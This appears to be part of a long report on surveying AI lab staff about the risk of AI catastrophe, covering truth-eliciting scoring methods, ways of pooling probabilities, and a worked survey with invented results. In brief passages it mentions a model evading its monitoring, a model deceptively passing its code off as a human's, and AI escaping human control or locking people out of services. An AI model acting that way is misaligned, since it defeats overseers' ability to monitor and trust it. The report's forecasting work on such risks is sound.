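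| Answer | Score if 60% say "above" | Score if 20% say "above" | Expected by someone who believes "above" | Expected by someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| Not above 10% | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of employee expect a higher score from telling the truth, even though nobody ever learns whether the risk really is above 10%.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method mainly by asking people which names they recognised. Some of the names were fake, and people paid according to their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the fakes. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) also found that the method made people more honest. But whether you recognise a name is a simple fact about yourself.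 An employee may have no settled p(doom) to report honestly, and the tests don't show that the score would help her form one.

The method also weakens some of the protections above. The host has to see an employee's real answer to score it, so she can't use a coin toss to hide it. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same amount, so a list of bonuses could help a manager guess who said what. The host should therefore make the payments itself. Even then, a $100 bonus is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks honesty could get her fired.

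### When the minority knows better

Prelec later used the same two questions to find the right answer when most people are wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it's a large and famous city. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expect to be outnumbered. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predict on average, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

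The two groups were about equally confident, so asking people how confident they are doesn't solve this problem. The useful difference was in how they expected others to answer. Those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions added little information to their votes.

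The art questions come closest to a lab's situation. Most artworks are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a painting sensibly guesses low. The average professional had a 30% chance of realising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel got it right only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Similarly, most lab employees may sensibly start by assuming that catastrophes are rare, and they would outvote the few who have seen evidence to the contrary.

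Suppose 30% of staff put the risk above 10%, but on average they predicted that only 20% would. The rule would favour "above 10%". A lab shouldn't simply accept that answer, because its staff can't look up the risk of extinction as they could a state capital. Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence", and they acknowledge that the rule can fail when the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

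The rule can also fail when supporters of one view are especially vocal. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, far fewer believed in scaling up existing methods than respondents guessed, probably because the believers were so outspoken. The rule would have counted that gap as strong evidence against scaling, but forecasters that same year badly underestimated how fast language models would improve. A lab with a few outspoken pessimists or optimists could have the same problem.

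### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in its 2022 tournament, is simpler. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same.

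*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. A randomly chosen third could win $100 for being close to the real outcomes, and another third could win it for being close to forecasts by a panel of superforecasters. The rest knew that winners would be drawn at random.

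People with an incentive to match the panel's forecasts were as accurate in their central estimates as people with an incentive to match the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive. On a measure that used the whole range of each forecast, the first group did slightly worse than the second. However, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, which gave them an incentive to be accurate that nothing could give a panel estimating extinction risk.

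In a second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid, and how much each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of deaths were far too low. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and deaths that year had nearly reached 317,000 by the end of September. The teams may have ranked the policies correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

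Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. They put the average difference at about 15%. It's easy to see why. Suppose an employee believes the risk is 20% but expects the other group's median to be 10%. If she dislikes missing the truth and missing the prize, and weights the squared errors by a and b, her best report is:

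(a × 20% + b × 10%) / (a + b)

If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will say 12.5%.

She has the same problem if she knows something the other group doesn't, and such knowledge is the main reason for asking insiders. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. That works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but if the lab has restricted an incident report to six people, everyone else's chance of finding it may be zero. An employee who has read the report would then earn more by leaving it out of her forecast, even though it is the most important thing she knows.

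Reciprocal scoring also tempts people to save effort by choosing a number they expect everyone else to think of. At a lab, that number may well be 10%. Two friends in different groups could also agree on their answers beforehand, and a lab's staff would have plenty of chances to do so.

### Being rewarded for a shared mistake

The Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring compare each person's answers only with other people's. If everyone at a lab has read the same flawed safety analysis and concluded that the risk is 2%, an employee who repeats 2% will score well under either method, while one who finds the flaw and says 20% may score poorly. The surprisingly popular rule can select her answer only if some colleagues share her view and the rest underestimate how many do.

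The truth serum's mathematical guarantee also assumes that people start with the same idea of how opinions might be distributed across the group, and that each expects the others to answer honestly. Safety researchers and sales staff may have very different ideas of what their colleagues think. If employees expect everyone else to give the official line, giving it too may earn them the best score.

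People could also coordinate. Suppose 30 of 100 employees answer "above 10%". Ninety of the 100 correctly predict that 30% will give this answer, but ten campaigners dishonestly predict 1%. The geometric mean of the predictions drops to about 21%, so "above 10%" looks surprisingly common. Each campaigner who gave that answer gains 0.34 from it but loses 0.78 for the bad prediction. The net loss would discourage people who want the bonus, but not people who want to change what the lab does.

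### Scoring events that come sooner

A lab can partly test employees' forecasts against reality by asking about earlier events that ought to change the risk estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, presents a method for finding such events. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

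Eight superforecasters and eleven experts then judged a selection of the questions. For each one, they gave the chance of the event and their probability of extinction if it happened. The team used these numbers to calculate how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. A question scores low if the event would greatly change the person's forecast but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change the forecast.

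The superforecasters found the questions for 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. The most informative one asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, voting or the internet. Even that question would have removed only about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. Most of that reduction came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have multiplied their estimate of extinction risk by 100 if it happened.

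A lab might ask, "Within the next year, will our security team confirm that a model in internal use evaded its monitoring without anyone telling it to?" Suppose Ana puts the risk of extinction at 12% and gives this event a 40% chance. She would raise her estimate to 18% if it happened, so to be consistent she must lower it to 8% if it didn't, because 0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 8 = 12. Ben puts the risk at 2% and gives the event a 10% chance. He would raise his estimate to 6% if it happened and lower it to about 1.6% if it didn't. By the institute's measure, the answer would remove about 3% of the uncertainty for each of them, which would make it a good question.

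If the event happens, Ana's Brier score is 0.36 and Ben's is 0.81, so Ana did better. The lab can also ask both for their p(doom) again. If Ben still says 2%, either he has learned something else since or he didn't mean what he said a year earlier. But the scores cover only their forecasts of the event, 40% and 10%, and nobody can check whether the event should have moved Ana's p(doom) to 18% or Ben's to 6%.

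The question's answer must not already be obvious. One of the institute's questions for 2030 would be answered "yes" if a top lab publicly reported deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced models. Anthropic's 2026 account of a model that tried to pass its code off as a human's would arguably be enough, so a lab would now learn little from asking it. Another question is about what safety leads at the top labs will say about extinction in a 2030 survey. The result would show whether they had become more worried, but not whether the increase was justified.

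Questions that can be answered sooner also tend to be less informative. The experts expected the 2030 questions to remove 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070. McCaslin and colleagues warn that their samples were tiny, that many forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, and that nobody knows how accurate people are at this kind of conditional forecast. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast some of the questions, and the series doesn't close until 2100.

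### Choosing between them

The right tool depends on why a lab distrusts its employees' answers.

| Problem | Tool | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could trace an answer to an employee | Outside host and minimum cell sizes | Can't report on the smallest and best-informed groups |
| Employees don't trust whoever collects the answers | Randomised response or a list experiment | Needs many more people and gives only the share above a threshold |
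| Employees have no reason to answer carefully or honestly | Bayesian truth serum or reciprocal scoring | Can punish someone for being right alone |
| A few people know something that most don't | Surprisingly popular rule | Relies on guesses about colleagues, which loud voices can distort |
| The outcome comes too late to score | Conditional trees | Can't test the link between the early event and extinction |

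To get several of these benefits, a lab could assign different methods to random groups of staff. But even if they all worked perfectly, the methods would only reveal what employees believe. They would not correct sincere but mistaken beliefs, such as the mortgage managers' faith in house prices.

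## How should the answers be combined, and what would a full survey look like?

Suppose five employees honestly put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their lab could correctly calculate a combined figure of 13.6%, 6.1% or 5%, depending on which of three common formulas it used.

### Three ways to pool five answers

The mean of the five answers is 13.6%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, is 6.1%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the five answers become 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.0655, and 0.0655/1.0655 is 6.1%. Forecasters also call this method averaging the log odds.

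The three formulas respond very differently when one person gives a more extreme answer.

| Formula | Original answers | 1% becomes one in a million | 50% becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.6% | 13.4% | 23.4% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.1% | 1.0% | 14.1% |

The best formula depends on why people disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of several formulas gives exactly the right probability. The mean is exact when one of the answers is right, each is equally likely to be right, and nobody can tell which one is. The geometric mean is exact for two forecasters who repeat the same evidence, or who have independent evidence but both exaggerate it by a certain amount, such as reporting odds of 16 to 1 when the evidence supports 4 to 1.

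The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that geometric means of odds can give risks for separate causes that don't add up to the total risk. Suppose Ana gives a 20% chance that AI escapes human control and destroys civilisation, and a 1% chance that terrorists use AI to do it. Ben gives 1% and 20%. If only one of these can happen, both put the total risk at 21%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 4.8% for each cause, or 9.6% in total, which is less than half of that 21%. The arithmetic means are 10.5% for each cause, which add up to 21%. A commenter suggested rescaling the results so that they add up. The post's author replied that the answer to one question would then depend on which other questions the survey included.

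The median ignores how extreme the outlying answers are, which is a good idea only if those answers are mistakes. Commenters on the post gave two examples with the same ten numbers. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1%, which is absurd. In the second, people estimate the chance that they will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine see a long sequence and say 1 in 100 million, but the tenth says 1 in 10 after looking it up and finding it in every known variant of the Covid virus. An employee who says 50% could be like the tenth person in either example, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

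In tests on ordinary forecasting questions, the median and the geometric mean mostly beat the mean, but often by very little. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which combined thirty forecasts per question, the median generally beat the mean. Commenters on the blog post say that both alternatives also beat the mean on the forecasting site Metaculus. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which combined ten AI-written forecasts per question, the median barely beat the mean, with Brier scores of 0.1138 and 0.1140. A single forecast scored 0.1182, so combining several forecasts mattered much more than the choice of formula. The formula matters far more for p(doom), where answers range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, and nobody can score the result.

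### Extremizing

The Good Judgment Project extremized its pooled forecasts, moving them further from 50%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) explains why this can help. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it twice, and it lands heads both times. Two forecasters each see a different one of the flips, so each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The average of their forecasts is also 2/3, but someone who saw both flips should say 4/5.

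Each forecaster gives odds of 2 to 1 and the right answer is 4 to 1, so squaring the pooled odds corrects the average. If both had watched the same flip, the right answer would still be 2 to 1, and squaring would count one piece of evidence twice. Their forecasts look identical in both cases, so the person combining them has to know whether the forecasters saw the same evidence.

Forecasters often use a smaller correction than squaring. Raising the lab's pooled odds of 0.0655 to the power 1.5 would give odds of 0.0168, lowering its estimate from 6.1% to 1.6%. This correction would make sense only if the five employees had largely separate evidence. But colleagues at a lab read the same incident reports and hear the same arguments, and Satopää and colleagues advise averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together, without further correction.

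Extremizing has a second problem, which would remain even if the evidence were independent. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that extremizing should, strictly speaking, move a forecast away from the probability people started with before they saw any evidence. 50% is only the usual stand-in for that probability. Suppose two people with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and the combined answer is 50%.

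People disagree about the right starting probability for human extinction, and the effect of extremizing depends on it. The same power of 1.5 would raise the five employees' pooled estimate from 6.1% to about 14% if they had started at 1%, but lower it to 1.6% if they had started at 50%. A lab therefore shouldn't extremize its staff's p(doom).

Another argument for extremizing is that random error pulls the mean towards 50%, because the scale stops at 0% and 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* notes that the median doesn't have this problem. Suppose everyone's evidence supports 2%, but careless thinking makes half the staff's odds five times too high and the other half's five times too low. Half will say 9.3% and half 0.4%, so the mean will be 4.8%. This is a reason to publish the median next to the mean.

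Averaging when you should multiply the odds also seems to do less harm than the reverse. Tammet and colleagues simulated people who bet on the combined forecasts of two sources. When the sources had independent evidence, those who bet on the mean still made money, but more slowly than those who multiplied the odds. When only one source's forecast applied and nobody knew which, those who multiplied the odds lost money. The geometric mean did fairly well in both cases, but the simulations had only two sources, and the results may not hold for a lab full of colleagues.

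### One number or many?

A lab could avoid choosing a formula by publishing the whole distribution of answers, broken down by type of job. Four of the five employees gave a figure below the mean of 13.6%. The mean would be the same if all five had said 13.6%, but outsiders would probably react differently. A breakdown by job would also let readers look at the group they trust more, whether that is safety researchers or product engineers.

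The best argument for a single number is that people have to make decisions. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe and costs 8% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worth buying if the risk is above 8%, so it is worth buying according to the mean of 13.6% but not according to the other two formulas. Officials can't do that calculation with a bar chart. If the survey doesn't give an average, journalists will work one out, and may choose the formula that gives the best headline. But if the results are broken down by group, campaigners on each side can quote the group that suits them, and people in small groups could be identified.

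On balance, the lab should report the distribution of answers for each group first, followed by the mean and median. It should describe all of these figures as summaries of what staff believe, not as "the risk". Officials who need one number can use the mean, because expected losses are proportional to probability, but they should also check whether using the median would change their decision.

### Setting up a survey

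Imagine a lab with 2,000 technical staff: 200 in safety, 800 who do research and train models, and 1,000 engineers. The lab hires a university survey centre as the host and gives the centre a staff list with each person's group, start date and a contact address outside the company's systems. From then on, the lab sees only what the host publishes.

Before sending any invitations, the host deposits a publication rule with a journal or another university. The rule fixes the publication date, the main figures, the smallest group the host will report on, and how the host will adjust for people who don't answer. If fewer than 40% answer, the host will publish only the widest possible range. The lab can remove trade secrets from employees' written reasons, but it can't change or block the numbers.

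The host invites all 200 safety staff and a random 200 from each of the other two groups. A random draw of 600 names from the whole list would include only about 60 safety staff. The host also invites all 240 technical employees who left in the past year.

One question on the form is, "What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 1 January 2051?" Another is about an outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Each person's p(doom) is the sum of these two answers. People can type any percentage, including decimals, as METR recommended after Anthropic's survey. The form shows no sample answers because they could pull people's estimates towards them.

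Employees answer on their own phones before they hear any colleague's answer. They also guess what share of their colleagues will put the risk at 10% or more. In addition, they answer ten test questions that the host can score within six months, such as how the next model will do on a private benchmark. Two weeks later, the host sends everyone a summary of the reasons people gave, without names or numbers, and asks for a second private estimate. Anyone can ask what a question means, and the host sends each clarification to everyone.

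### Invented results, from raw answers to a range

All the results below are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose everyone's p(doom) was one of five figures.

| Group | Staff | Invited | Replied | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 200 | 200 | 160 | 0 | 16 | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| Research and training | 800 | 200 | 120 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 24 | 12 |
| Engineering | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |

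The median estimate is 20% among safety staff, 5% among research staff and 1% among engineering staff. Of the 380 people who replied, 160 (42%) put the risk at 10% or more. But safety staff are overrepresented, at 42% of the replies and only 10% of the workforce, mainly because the host invited all of them. Weighting each group by its true size lowers the share who put the risk at 10% or more to 28.5%.

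The host then runs three separate checks on that weighted figure. First, it adds the former employees, of whom half replied and 40% put the risk at 10% or more. Second, it replaces people's first estimates with their second ones. Third, six months later, it uses only the answers from the half of each group that did better on the test questions. Splitting each group separately prevents safety staff from gaining extra weight just because they read more incident reports.

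| Version | Share at 10% or more | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All replies counted equally | 42% | 14.6% |
| Weighted by group size | 28.5% | 10.1% |
| Weighted, with leavers added | 29.7% | 10.6% |
| Weighted, second estimates | 31% | 9.6% |
| Weighted, better half on test questions | 33% | 11.9% |
| Weighted, allowing for people who didn't reply | 23–34% | 8.2–12.1% |
| The same, with sampling error | 19–40% | 7–14% |

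Former employees gave higher estimates than current staff but hardly changed the result, because there were only 240 of them. After reading the reasons, more people put the risk at 10% or above, but the mean fell because some of those who had said 50% lowered their estimates to 20%.

Under the publication rule, people in each group who didn't reply were assumed to be between half and one and a half times as likely as those who did to say 10% or more. That gives a range of 23% to 34% for the share who would say 10% or more. Manski's bounds, which require no assumption about the people who didn't reply, run from 17% to 60%. Sampling error widens the 23–34% range to 19–40%.

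The host can therefore report that roughly 19% to 40% of the lab's technical staff put the risk at 10% or more, and that the median estimate is 5%. The unweighted figure of 42% falls outside this range. The range describes what staff believe, not how likely a catastrophe is. Colleagues make many of the same errors, so estimates from these 380 people may be only as informative about the risk itself as estimates from a handful of independent people.

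The formula matters more than any of these corrections. On the weighted answers, the mean is 10.1%, the median 5% and the geometric mean of odds 3.2%. Extremizing with the power 1.5 would lower the geometric mean to 0.6%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so suppose the host had replaced each zero with one in a million. If everyone who said 0.1% had typed zero, the result would then have been 1.3% instead of 3.2%. An alarmed analyst could choose 14.6% from these results and a relaxed one 0.6%, so the host has to choose its formulas before it sees the answers.

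Suppose employees also guessed, on average, that only 15% of their colleagues would say 10% or more. The lab's managers would learn that nearly twice as many people are worried as the staff think, but the host wouldn't use the guesses to adjust the estimate.

The host repeats the survey a year later and uses private codes to match people's answers. Suppose 1,760 of the original staff are still there, 28% of them put the risk at 10% or more, and none of them has changed their mind. The lab has also hired 1,000 people, of whom 10% say the same. The overall share falls from 28.5% to about 21%. Without the matched answers, a journalist could reasonably report that the lab's staff were becoming less worried, even though only the makeup of the staff had changed.

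### Practical objections

A lab's lawyers will worry about the results being used in court. Before the survey starts, the host should decide when to delete the records that link people to their answers, because deleting them once a lawsuit looks likely could break the law. The published tables could still end up in court whatever the host does. This worry is weaker at a lab whose leaders already speak openly about the risk. At Anthropic, a staff median of 5% would hardly add to the legal exposure, because Dario Amodei has already publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%.

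Companies may refuse. Outsiders could then build a list of employees from published papers and professional profiles, but it would miss many of the engineers and security staff. They could also press the companies' leaders, some of whom have said publicly that they are worried. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the government for ways to slow AI down, include OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They would find it awkward to oppose a survey of how worried their staff are.

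A joint survey of several labs might be easier to accept, because no company would have to go first. It could also help employees by showing them what staff at other labs think. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands that Anthropic had rejected. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and that this would work only if "none of us know where the others stand".

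Once governments pay attention to the results, some employees may agree to exaggerate their answers. If employees who would honestly say 20% answer 100% instead, they raise the mean but not the share of staff who answer 10% or more, because that share already included them. If 60 of the 2,000 staff would honestly say 5% but agree to say 100%, that share rises by about three percentage points, though a sudden cluster of answers at 100% would reveal the coordination. A large enough campaign could still distort any survey, so governments shouldn't make rules that depend directly on the result, such as an automatic pause when the median reaches 10%.

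The hardest objection to answer is false precision. Someone who has never thought beyond "it's quite possible" will type 10%, and the host will calculate with it as if it were a measurement. The host can reduce the problem by rounding its results and by asking people how far their estimate might move after a month of study. But leaving out the numbers would be worse. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". That is a clear warning from someone who knows the field, but "could" might mean 5% or 80%, so nobody can combine it with anyone else's view.

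### Who could run it

None of the obvious organisations to run the survey is ideal. AI Impacts has the most experience of surveying AI researchers, but critics accuse it of an alarmist slant. The Forecasting Research Institute is good at writing questions that it can score later. METR has worked inside several labs but depends on them for access. A university survey centre could host the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute could write the test questions, and a known sceptic and a known pessimist could both approve the wording.

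*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, also starts with a survey of lab employees, to find out whether researchers would accept any version of a conditional pledge. If at least a certain number of employees signed at every frontier lab, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, each signer would stop working on making AI more capable for some months. Signers would give their real names, which would stay secret unless enough people signed. A website would show a running count for each lab without naming the lab.

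The author admits to having no real solution for checking that respondents work at a lab without alerting their employer or linking their names to their answers. Even a message to a work email address carries some risk. The author also expects the survey would need approval from an ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

A survey with the company's cooperation largely avoids this problem, because the staff list shows who works there. Otherwise, the organisers have to verify employment themselves. The February letter shows that many employees will trust outsiders to do this. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signers, all verified as current staff, about half of whom kept their names off the public list. But the signers were volunteers, not a random sample, and the count excludes employees who won't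 trust any organiser with their name.

A cryptographic tool called a blind signature would help verify that respondents work at a lab while keeping their answers anonymous. One organisation checks an employee's payslip on a video call and signs a random code without seeing it, as a clerk might stamp a form through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The employee then sends the signed code and her answers to a second organisation, which can confirm that the signature is genuine but can't tell whose code it is. Each employee gets only one code, so nobody can answer twice. The first organisation still knows who took part, which might deter some people.

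The pledge would give outsiders information that a belief survey can't, because signers might lose their jobs, and some foreign staff would then have 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor their visas. That risk would also make the pledge a poor measure of p(doom). A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% but depends on a visa may not sign, while a rich colleague who puts it at 5% may. According to the proposal, governments could take a low number of signatures as evidence that researchers are reluctant to act. That's fair, but it wouldn't show that researchers think AI is safe.

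The survey that asks employees for probabilities should also be separate from the one that asks whether they would stop work. If employees know that their p(doom) will be used to decide whether a walkout goes ahead, those who want one have a reason to exaggerate, and others may not reply because they fear for their jobs. A host could collect and publish the probabilities first, then let somebody else run the second survey.
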